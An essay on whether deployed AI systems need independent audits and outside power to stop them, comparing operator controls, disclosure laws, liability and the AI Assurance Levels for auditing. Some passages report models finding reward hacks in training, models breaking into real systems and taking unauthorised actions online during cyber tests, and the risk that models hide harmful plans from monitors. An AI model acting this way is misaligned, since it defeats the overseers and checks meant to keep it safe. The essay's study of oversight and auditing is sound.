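# Do deployed AI systems need outside audits and outside power to stop them, beyond the operator's own controls?

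## What the question means: internal controls, audits and the right to intervene

Companies that build advanced AI systems also do much of the checking on them. They test a model before release, decide who may use it and for what, watch for misuse, and switch features off when something goes wrong. They mostly write the rules for this themselves. By September 2026, policymakers, advocates and industry leaders were also calling for independent assessment, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, an overview of US bills and industry plans. A more demanding idea is to let a public authority order a company to change an AI system or turn it off.

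Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, notes that people often use the terms auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to expose its weak points) interchangeably. One person who calls for an audit may want a voluntary check against a list of good practices, while another may want evidence that a regulator can use to bring a case.

### Who runs a deployed system

Suppose a company builds an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and sells it to hospitals. The agent reads patient records, books tests and drafts medication orders for a nurse or doctor to approve.

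The company is the developer because it trained the model, and the operator because it runs the system and can change, restrict or switch it off. The hospital is a business customer that pays for the agent, connects it to the records and decides which wards get it. The nurse is the user. The patient has none of these roles but bears most of the risk. If the company had licensed its model from another firm, it could still switch off the agent, but only the other firm could retrain the model. With the most advanced systems, one company is usually both developer and operator.

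Those systems come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Each law sets its own threshold, and laws also use the other terms differently. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the "provider" is roughly the developer, and the "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, here the hospital. "Operator" in that law covers both of them plus importers, distributors and others, which is much wider than the meaning given above.

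In ordinary speech, "deployed" means released to the public. Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once people inside or outside the company can put it to direct, economically relevant use. Their definition therefore includes internal deployment, in which a company makes a working system available only within its own organisation. This is routine. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal commentary since revised. Anthropic made substantial in-house use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them.

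Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal deployment matters for oversight. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's version would have, such as changing experimental code or starting to train another model. Because nobody outside the company sees it work, it generates no customer complaints, independent research or press coverage. In the hospital example, the company's engineers might already be using a newer agent, with its filters off, to write the next release, without any hospital knowing that it existed. A definition of "deployed" that covered only public products would leave out some of the systems with the widest permissions and the fewest outside observers.

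The law on internal use of AI systems is unsettled. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and a model that helps build the next model doesn't fit clearly into either category.

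### What the operator already does

Internal controls are the operator's own safeguards: testing, monitoring, access limits, release decisions, incident response and internal review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For the hospital agent, the company might first decide how often a drafted order may miss a known allergy. It would then list the ways that could happen and estimate the rate by running the agent on old cases. It would compare the result with its limit and, if the agent missed too many allergies, fix the fault or hold back the release. A safety framework is a company's published rules for what it will test and what safeguards it will add as its models grow more capable.

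An operator's controls continue after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an incident-response plan for models already in use. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which draws on that plan, lists the available measures: restrict particular users, cap how often they can call the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. So while a system runs on the operator's own machines, the operator already has most of the technical means an outside authority might want to use. Outside rights would mainly change who else may inspect the system and who else may decide when to act.

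### Tests, inspections, audits and certificates

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Somebody gives the hospital agent 500 invented records, each with an allergy, and counts how many it misses. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation behind it.)

In an external audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check whether an operator's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Suppose the company tells customers that a pharmacist reviews every reported error within a day. An auditor would pull the error reports, check the times, interview the pharmacists and report whether the claim holds. The 500 invented records would be useful to that auditor, but they couldn't show whether anyone reads the error reports. Audits differ in how much confidence they can give,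 and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels.

Other industries have settled terms for the remaining kinds of check. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US government primer, follows the international standards. An inspection is an examination of a particular product, process or installation, often with some professional judgement. An inspector might visit one hospital to confirm that it runs the approved version of the agent and that staff cannot skip the approval screen. The result generally holds only for what the inspector examined, so another hospital could be running a different version. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or system meets specified requirements, such as a certificate that the company shows to buyers. Accreditation is the separate job of checking the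 certifiers.

If the company issues the statement itself, the statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps note that industries generally rely on these declarations when a failure would do little harm, or when there are suitable penalties or ways to take bad products off the market.

It also matters who does the checking. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three parties and gives government a separate role:

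- First-party review: the company tests its own agent.
- Second-party review: a hospital tries the agent on its own past cases before signing a contract.
- Third-party review: a laboratory with no interest in the sale tests the agent.

In AI, the term "third-party" is applied broadly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, includes outside assessors whom a developer brings in because it lacks the expertise or staff for a test. Their work may be excellent, but it is closer to extra capacity for the company's own testing than to an audit, because the assessors are not there to check a claim. Bogen suggests looking at who controls the inquiry: who picks the systems, who decides which questions the assessor may ask, and who decides what the public can read.

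### Seeing and acting

The phrase "outside oversight" covers two different rights, the right to see and the right to intervene. The right to see means access to documents, logs, models and staff. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of things a company could open to outsiders. At the lowest level of access, an outsider can send questions to the model and read the answers, as any customer can. Deeper access includes the model's internal workings, versions with few safeguards, records of computing use, board minutes, interviews with employees and a seat in meetings.

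Interference rights are legal powers, held by someone other than the operator, to order correction, restriction, suspension, shutdown or recall. These powers may belong to a minister who has almost no access to the system rather than to an auditor who has full access. Some bodies have both access and the power to intervene, including the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the Office's power to demand access to a model separately from its power to require measures against one.

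The two rights are easy to confuse because people who propose audits usually hope for more than information. Bogen sorts the goals of assessment into four groups (inform, evaluate, communicate, change) and observes that nearly all of them depend on the assumption that the findings will somehow lead the company to fix what is wrong. Proposals differ sharply on whether embarrassment, lost customers, a lawsuit or a binding order would make the company act.

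In the hospital example, suppose that after an update the agent starts to leave allergy warnings off some orders for patients whose records came from an older computer system. The company's monitoring shows that nurses are rejecting more drafts than usual, but the product team decides that the figures are within the normal range and carries on. The table lists what outsiders could add, from the mildest step to the most drastic.

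| Step | What the outsider may do | What it adds to the company's own controls |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents, logs and test results | Someone without a stake in the product sees the rejection figures |
| Inspect | Enter the premises, examine the running system, question staff | Inspectors learn that nobody tested the update on the older records |
| Order a correction | Require a fix by a set date | The company must restore the warnings even if its product team thinks the fault is minor |
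| Restrict or throttle | Limit functions, users or volume | The agent may go on booking tests but may not draft medication orders |
| Suspend | Halt the service until the operator meets a condition | Staff write all orders by hand until the agent passes a new test |
| Shut down | End the service | The company must retire the agent |
| Recall | Reach copies already in customers' hands | Hospitals that run the agent on their own servers must disable it |

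Requesting information and inspecting belong to the right to see. Everything from the ordered correction onwards is an interference right. A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to suspend or shut down a system. Under the EU AI Act, disabling a system that customers already have counts as a recall, while keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market is a "withdrawal". Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and a recall order to the developer will not retrieve the copies.

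The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks, already contains most of this ladder. National authorities may demand technical documents, including access to embedded software, and may inspect without warning. If they find a risk or a breach, they must first require the company to correct it within a set period. If the company fails to act or the risk persists, they must ensure that the product's sale is restricted or prohibited, or that the product is taken off the market. If nothing else can remove a serious risk, the product must be banned, withdrawn or recalled. The regulation also protects companies by requiring measures to be proportionate and authorities to give their exact grounds. Companies get at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, when they are heard afterwards. Member states may also require an authority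 to apply to a court before it uses a power. A "power to stop" can therefore mean anything from an order that takes effect the same day to a request that a judge may refuse.

### What "requires" could mean

The claim that deployed AI systems need outside audits, or an outside power to stop them, could mean that the systems would do more harm without these outside checks. Testing it would require evidence on how often internal controls miss serious failures and whether outsiders would have caught them in time. The claim is also stronger than saying that audits help, since audits could be useful but unnecessary if lawsuits or insurers would produce the same caution.

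The claim could instead be about public trust. The hospital's agent might be safe even if the hospital has no good way of knowing that. Brundage and colleagues give two separate motives for audits, making AI safer and letting people invest in and deploy it with confidence, and say that these sometimes call for different kinds of audit. Ten years of audits that found nothing wrong might greatly increase trust while doing little to improve safety.

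A separate complaint, about legitimacy, is that a private company decides what risks other people will run, and the patient has no say. The complaint would still apply even if the company always decided well. Kwon and Casper make a version of it about internal deployment, which they say lets private actors make consequential choices about AI without external accountability. Failure rates cannot settle this complaint, although they can affect how much weight it deserves.

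### The positions and the disputes between them

There are three possible answers. The first is that operators' own controls are enough, because the company that runs a system knows it best, can act fastest and has strong reasons to keep it safe. The second is that independent audits are also needed so that outsiders can check the company's claims against non-public evidence, though the company still decides what to do. The third is that a public authority also needs the power to order that a system be corrected, restricted or stopped when the company will not act on its own.

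Much of the disagreement comes down to four points that evidence can at least partly test.

1. Do internal controls catch failures in time? If they reliably do, most of the safety case for outsiders falls away.
2. How much must an auditor see? If a sound audit needs access that companies cannot safely give, a law that requires audits may produce little more than paperwork.
3. Can auditors stay independent of the companies that let them in, and often pay them? A captured auditor could be worse than none, because people would rely on the result.
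4. Would governments use a power to stop AI systems well? They might act too late or on poor information, or turn the power against companies they dislike.

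## The case that operators' own controls are enough

The best-known American developers all now give outsiders some access to their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later renamed CAISSI), the US Commerce Department centre that evaluates advanced models, to let it test models before release. None of these companies appears to argue that it has no use for outside testers. The remaining case for relying on operators' own controls is that outsiders may well help, but the company should decide whether to call them in, when, and how much to show them.

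The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, sets out this milder view. It says outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work and corporate governance but does not replace them, because the internal teams know the system deeply. Outsiders can confirm the company's own tests by re-running them or by checking that they measure the right thing. They can also challenge its safety claims with their own methods. For a model far from any danger threshold, a targeted check may be enough, while a model near one might also need independent methods. The Forum is describing its members' practice and does not argue outright against legal mandates, but it recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and leaves developers to judge when that is.

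US federal policy has taken a similar approach. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the White House briefly explored government review of such models before release. Its June order set up only a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

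### How one company's controls work

Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes so much, though it does not fully hold the view that operators' own controls are enough. It says on its Transparency Hub that it has proposed a third-party testing regime. Its latest full account of its controls is a 186-page risk report from August 2026.

The controls start from a safety framework. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The policy names capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, currently in chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions). The company sets these thresholds and can move them. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its own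 three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months in the next version to avoid rushed work. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

Testing begins during training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how staff first screened the training tasks for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task. They fixed many faulty tasks but missed some, and the company has not measured how well the screening works. Staff then monitored the training itself. For the final risk estimate, they separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past the company's monitoring and security. The August report relies heavily on the claim that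 current models are unlikely to be able to hide harmful plans from tests and monitors. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

Access then widens in stages. Anthropic first let staff use Mythos Preview internally, then gave access to a small set of customers, and held back general release. Anthropic (2026) says it released a later model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of that model's capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company does not plan to release a still stronger system, which it calls Model 2. Model 2 has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, although staff already use it.

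Once a model is running, classifiers (separate models that scan requests and answers) block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic's 2024 plan added slower checks. A cheap model would read conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and staff would patch newly discovered ways around the classifiers. For use inside the company, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists after-the-fact monitoring, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and protection of the model's weights.

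If these layers fail, operators rely on incident response. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

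The company also gives people inside it ways to challenge its conclusions. Employees can use an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, or an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. An internal Stress-Testing Team reads the passages that Anthropic removes from the public versions of its risk reports and comments on whether the cuts are justified. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect members of the board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal documents and messages. After 24 minutes, the model returned a broadly favourable review with three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms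 fair and published them with the report.

Finally, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares it with its board and the Trust. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### Knowledge and speed

The people who built a system know it better than any outsider, and they can change it without asking permission. In the April breach, it is hard to imagine any regulator finding the right people, understanding the flaw and issuing an order in 90 minutes, even under the urgent procedure in the EU's general product rules, which skips the usual wait for the company's response.

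However, the response time counts only from when Anthropic learned of the stolen access through an outside tip. By then, the access had been open for several weeks. In a second, much longer failure, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the same contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought flagged conversations to someone's attention.

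When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model read every message people had sent in those months. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. No outsider could have done that review as thoroughly, which supports the argument from knowledge. But Anthropic also concluded that similar faults it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought.

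Together, the two cases are a good reason to leave the power to stop a system with its operator, but a weaker reason to rule out outside audits. The strength of the reply depends on whether such failures are typical, which has to be judged from the record of incidents in a later section. It also depends on whether an auditor would have found the setting, though one who only sent questions to the model would not have.

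### The state of the science

Engineers can certify a bridge because they agree on what load it must bear, but no such agreement exists for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the field has no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, that assessors design their studies differently, and that their results are hard to compare. Few organisations can carry out these assessments. Models answer differently from one run to the next, and small changes of wording can shift a score. A legal duty to pass an audit might therefore lock today's poor tests into law, and companies would train and tune their models for the tests.

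Anthropic's experience supports the premise. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. By August the models scored too high on its clearest capability tests for those tests to measure further gains.

But a company's own verdict depends on the same science. If nobody can measure the danger reliably, a rating of "low" is a judgement call whoever makes it, and an interested party's judgement deserves more checking. Much of what an auditor would examine also needs no advanced science, such as whether a filter was running on contractor traffic. Some of the weakness of outside audits comes from limited access. The Forum says that re-running a company's tests may take a near-identical version of the model,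 the exact prompts and the scoring rules, all of which the company holds. It adds that outsiders who can re-run the tests often find subtle but important problems, including plain errors in the original testing. The case for certifying that a model is safe is weak for now, but the case for checking a company's factual claims is much stronger, provided auditors get to see enough, which a later section examines.

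### Outsiders as a security risk

Each outsider with access to a company's models gives attackers another target. In March 2026, someone stole one of METR's keys to an AI company's models. METR (2026) explained on 31 August that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A fault in the AI-written app silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. METR's staff were slow to notice because they routinely run very large tests and had grown used to odd error messages. The credits also had no spending limit.

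The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. METR keeps access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards behind separate barriers, and it found no sign that the thief got past them.

A second incident, in May, came closer to being serious. Attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, were probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or took anything.

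METR regards both episodes as near-misses. After the theft it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, told the AI company and brought in its security consultants. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, added spending alerts to keys where it could, and started security reviews for any app a researcher puts online. In February METR (2026) had already described strict protections, including phishing-resistant logins and limits on what could run on its computers, but these did not protect a researcher's personal server.

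*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two incidents that support the argument more strongly. In one, Claude models broke into real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in a third party's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Both times the models were running without their cyber safeguards, as this kind of test requires, so more outside testing of this kind would mean running more models without those safeguards, and in more places.

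But operators run the same risk on a larger scale in their ordinary business. The contractors who obtained a key in April could use Mythos Preview, and for about two weeks that model ran without its biological filters. The thief in the METR case got only what a customer could buy. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the 50,000 people on the contractor platforms, and Anthropic says that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. An audit team would be far smaller. Its access could also be confined to the company's own machines, for instance by having evaluators work inside the company. A later section discusses whether they could do so and stay independent.

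### False comfort and cost

Audits might also make people feel safer than they should. Anthropic, for example, holds an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate concerns how a company organises its work, so a hospital buyer would be wrong to take it to mean that every filter was running.

Two reviews of risk reports can both be called independent yet differ a great deal in depth. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote (*Review of the "Misalignment in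 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR put those limits at the top of its review, which largely answers the worry, because readers are less likely to over-trust an audit when the auditor states its scope and level of confidence. Self-assessment can mislead in the same way. In February Anthropic published a rating of "very low" while the contractor gap was still open, which it has since corrected to "low". Nobody outside the company had been in a position to question the original rating. The worry is more serious if companies choose and pay their auditors, because that arrangement may itself produce false comfort.

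Mandatory audits would burden small firms most and help entrench the largest, because much of the expense is the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. The Forum adds that fully re-running a company's tests takes a great deal of time and computing power. Big developers might also book most of the few qualified assessors. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, and US bills on frontier AI often apply only above a high threshold of computing power, spending or revenue. That works as long as dangerous capabilities stay expensive to develop. If a small company could build a model with the same capabilities, the exemption would leave out a developer that the law was meant to cover.

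### Disclosure, liability and reputation

The remaining argument is that companies are already accountable to others. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, come closest to writing this into law. They require large developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and to publish a safety framework, with redactions where necessary. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours under RAISE and by a deadline that depends on severity under SB 53. Only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary addition.

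Both bills at some stage would have required outside evaluation. New York's requirement was in the first version and was removed after fierce opposition. California legislators added one in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text, under which developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The disclosure model is based on the idea that a company that must publish its promises will face consequences for breaking them, because employees, journalists, customers and courts can all hold it to them.

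These laws are narrow. CSIS found that current US bills set a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a hospital agent that drops allergy warnings from a few hundred orders would fall well below that bar. Companies can also disclose only what they know. Anthropic's February report could not reveal the contractor gap because the company, as it later said, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An employee who didn't know about the setting could not have blown the whistle on it either.

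Liability could in principle cover what disclosure does not. If a developer must pay for the harm its system does, it has a reason to spend on safety until another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected damages. No regulator has to work out the right safeguards. Insurers might also require inspections before they offer cover, which would lead to audits without a mandate. This could work tolerably well for the hospital agent, because a patient who reacts to a drug on the allergy list has a clear injury, a record of the order and a defendant who can pay.

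The incentive weakens as the harm gets larger or harder to trace. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit adds no further caution once damages would exceed that amount, as they could well do in the catastrophes that SB 53 and RAISE address. Suppose one of the contractors had learned something dangerous from an unfiltered model and used it in an attack a year later. A victim would have had to connect the attack to one conversation among 133 million, none of which the company's systems had flagged. Damages also come after the injury, so they are poorly suited to harm that nobody can undo. Audits would make lawsuits work better, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs a reliable record of what the company did.

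The remaining incentive is reputation. Anthropic itself disclosed the contractor gap and its corrected rating, and thezvi, a frequent critic, credited it for revealing alarming things it did not have to. But thezvi doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a serious problem, because the company had noticed the break-ins that happened during its cybersecurity tests only in a later review. That review was prompted by events at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic got the bad headlines even though it was the one that had checked.

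## The case for independent audits, and the laws that require them

Advocates of independent audits start from companies' incentives. If a company gets bad headlines for finding faults in its own filters, its rivals have a reason not to look for faults in theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers pay for precautions and careless ones make the same claims without that expense, because buyers cannot tell the two apart. They argue that an auditor with no stake in the result could tell them apart if the companies opened their records.

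### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The operator holds the evidence. Test results, incident logs and filter settings sit on its own machines, and outsiders see what it chooses to show them.
2. The operator gains from a favourable reading. If it concludes that a model is safe enough, it can release the model on schedule.
3. The operator does not bear all the harm. Much of it falls on users and bystanders, and the damage may exceed what the company owns.
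4. Publication cannot close the gap, because the company has good reasons to keep some of the details secret.

If all four are true, someone independent has to examine the secret material in confidence and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are accurate. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already work this way.

Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a release early to keep a launch date. They also treat the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. Even a company that sincerely wants to be safe can still misread its own results, because people in close-knit teams stop voicing doubts and explain warnings away. An outsider sees the results without having been part of the team, and one who has worked with several developers may recognise a fault that a particular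 company is meeting for the first time.

Some safety details also need to stay secret. A full account of how a filter detects requests about biological weapons would help people evade it, and a map of where a company keeps its model weights would help thieves steal them. Companies already withhold parts of their thinking about chemical and biological attacks for this reason. Even if they published everything, most readers could not judge it. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI agent does not have the staff to interpret thousands of pages of test logs, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to try.

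Some evidence suggests that outsiders find safety problems insiders miss. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. But the companies had agreed to these tests, so the results are better evidence of what outsiders can find with a company's help than of what auditors would find at a company required to admit them.

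### Which premise each critic rejects

Critics of this argument tend to reject one of its premises. Some rely on liability and argue that the operator does bear the harm, because courts can make it pay damages, although that threat is weakest for the largest disasters. Others rely on reputation and argue that a flattering safety rating doesn't help a company in the long run, because a company caught with a false one loses customers. But this requires someone to discover that the rating is false, which is hard to do from outside the company.

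California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are based on the view that publication is enough. But both let companies redact what they publish, so readers may never see the details most in dispute. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a company's own teams know its systems best. That is a good reason to give auditors time and help from the company's engineers, but it does not show that the engineers' own assessment is enough.

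The four premises assume, without saying so, that competent auditors exist and have standards to audit against. The California Chamber of Commerce challenged this assumption when it opposed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors. At a committee hearing covered by Citizen Portal, its witness called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". This seems the most serious of the objections, and Brundage and colleagues partly agree with it. They say that standards are at an early stage and that auditing could decline into a checkbox exercise. They would begin anyway, and develop accreditation and a body to check the auditors along the way.

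People who want public authorities to have the power to intervene may accept every premise above and still doubt that an auditor's findings will change what the company does.

The argument also does not show that the law should require audits. Brundage and colleagues offer a further reason to require them: audits cost money, so if only some companies undergo them, the responsible ones bear an expense their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the weakest firms. Even so, their two main recommendations for spreading audits rely on insurance and government purchasing. For instance, a government could refuse to buy AI for hospitals from an unaudited developer.

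### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including the models it never releases. They name four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

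They argue for such a wide scope mainly because an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. They call this an abstraction error and give four ways it happens.

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product while a riskier one runs elsewhere.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the report describes a system that no longer exists.
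- Each component is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still carry it out in pieces when it works as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but the machines that store the model's weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

Anthropic's contractor gap was close to the first of these, since a careful audit of the main products would have come out clean.

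To avoid such errors, the lead auditor would combine evidence about the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. Hardware matters because an undisclosed large training run would still show up in chip use. Governance includes who may approve a release, what incentives they face, and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. Because settings can change in a day, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically, review big events such as a new release when they happen, and study slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year. Findings would expire once the facts behind them had changed.

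### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits on a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but are likely to miss deliberate deception. At the two higher levels, they also look for deception.

**AAL-1, limited assurance.** The audit covers one system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, and see its written reasoning and the raw scores it uses to choose words. They also receive an overview of the safeguards and an organisation chart, and interview key staff. They take the company's word for much of the rest. An AAL-1 team could measure how often the hospital agent misses an allergy, but would have to trust the company's claim that hospitals run the version the team tested. The team should notice dangerous abilities that standard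 tests reveal and obvious gaps in the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. They estimate the cost very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000, and count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** This audit takes months and covers the company's wider practices. The auditors get partial access to the inner workings of several systems, samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They also read the records of release decisions and ask staff how those decisions were actually made. This should expose sloppy work, hand-picked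 test results and ignored rules in the areas the auditors sample. They would miss faults in other areas and any training run the company hid. The audit might cost $1 million or more.

At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring covers the company's deployments and computing use, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. The auditors would have a fair chance of seeing the hospital agent's faulty update when it went out. They should catch most concealment, though they could still miss it if the company had tampered with the monitoring itself. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

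At **AAL-4, very high assurance**, the auditors assume that a company with large resources may be doing all it can to cheat. Several independently chosen teams work continuously and inspect sites without warning. They use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The cheating they still can't detect is mostly of kinds that no expert has thought of. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from the verification of arms control treaties, and think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. They expect AAL-3 and AAL-4 to cost several million dollars a year.

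They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These might be the companies that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. In January 2026, they thought companies could achieve AAL-2 by mid-2026 by investing in ways to protect their secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

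So at the levels they recommend for now, auditors assume that the company is not deceiving them. Such audits work well against groupthink and careless work, but much less well against a company with something to hide. Their cost is a poor argument against them, since even $1 million is only 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which Illinois begins to require an audit.

### Checking a company against its own rules

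Under a narrower proposal, an outside reviewer would check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. The reviewer would check whether the company ran the promised tests on time and added the safeguards required by its thresholds. For example, anyone with the framework and the test records could have established that Anthropic missed its own testing deadline in 2024.

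This largely avoids the Chamber of Commerce's objection, because the framework supplies the standard. It also limits how much the reviewer's opinions about AI risk can affect the result.

The drawback is that the company writes the rules. If it changes a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for novel weapons, the reviewer must apply the new wording and has no say in whether the change was wise. A framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" is also easy to comply with. If companies are penalized for breaking promises but not for making vague ones, their lawyers will prefer vague promises. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by letting auditors set their own measures and compare companies with the best practice elsewhere, but that again raises the problem of deciding what the best practice is.

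### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois chose the narrower kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

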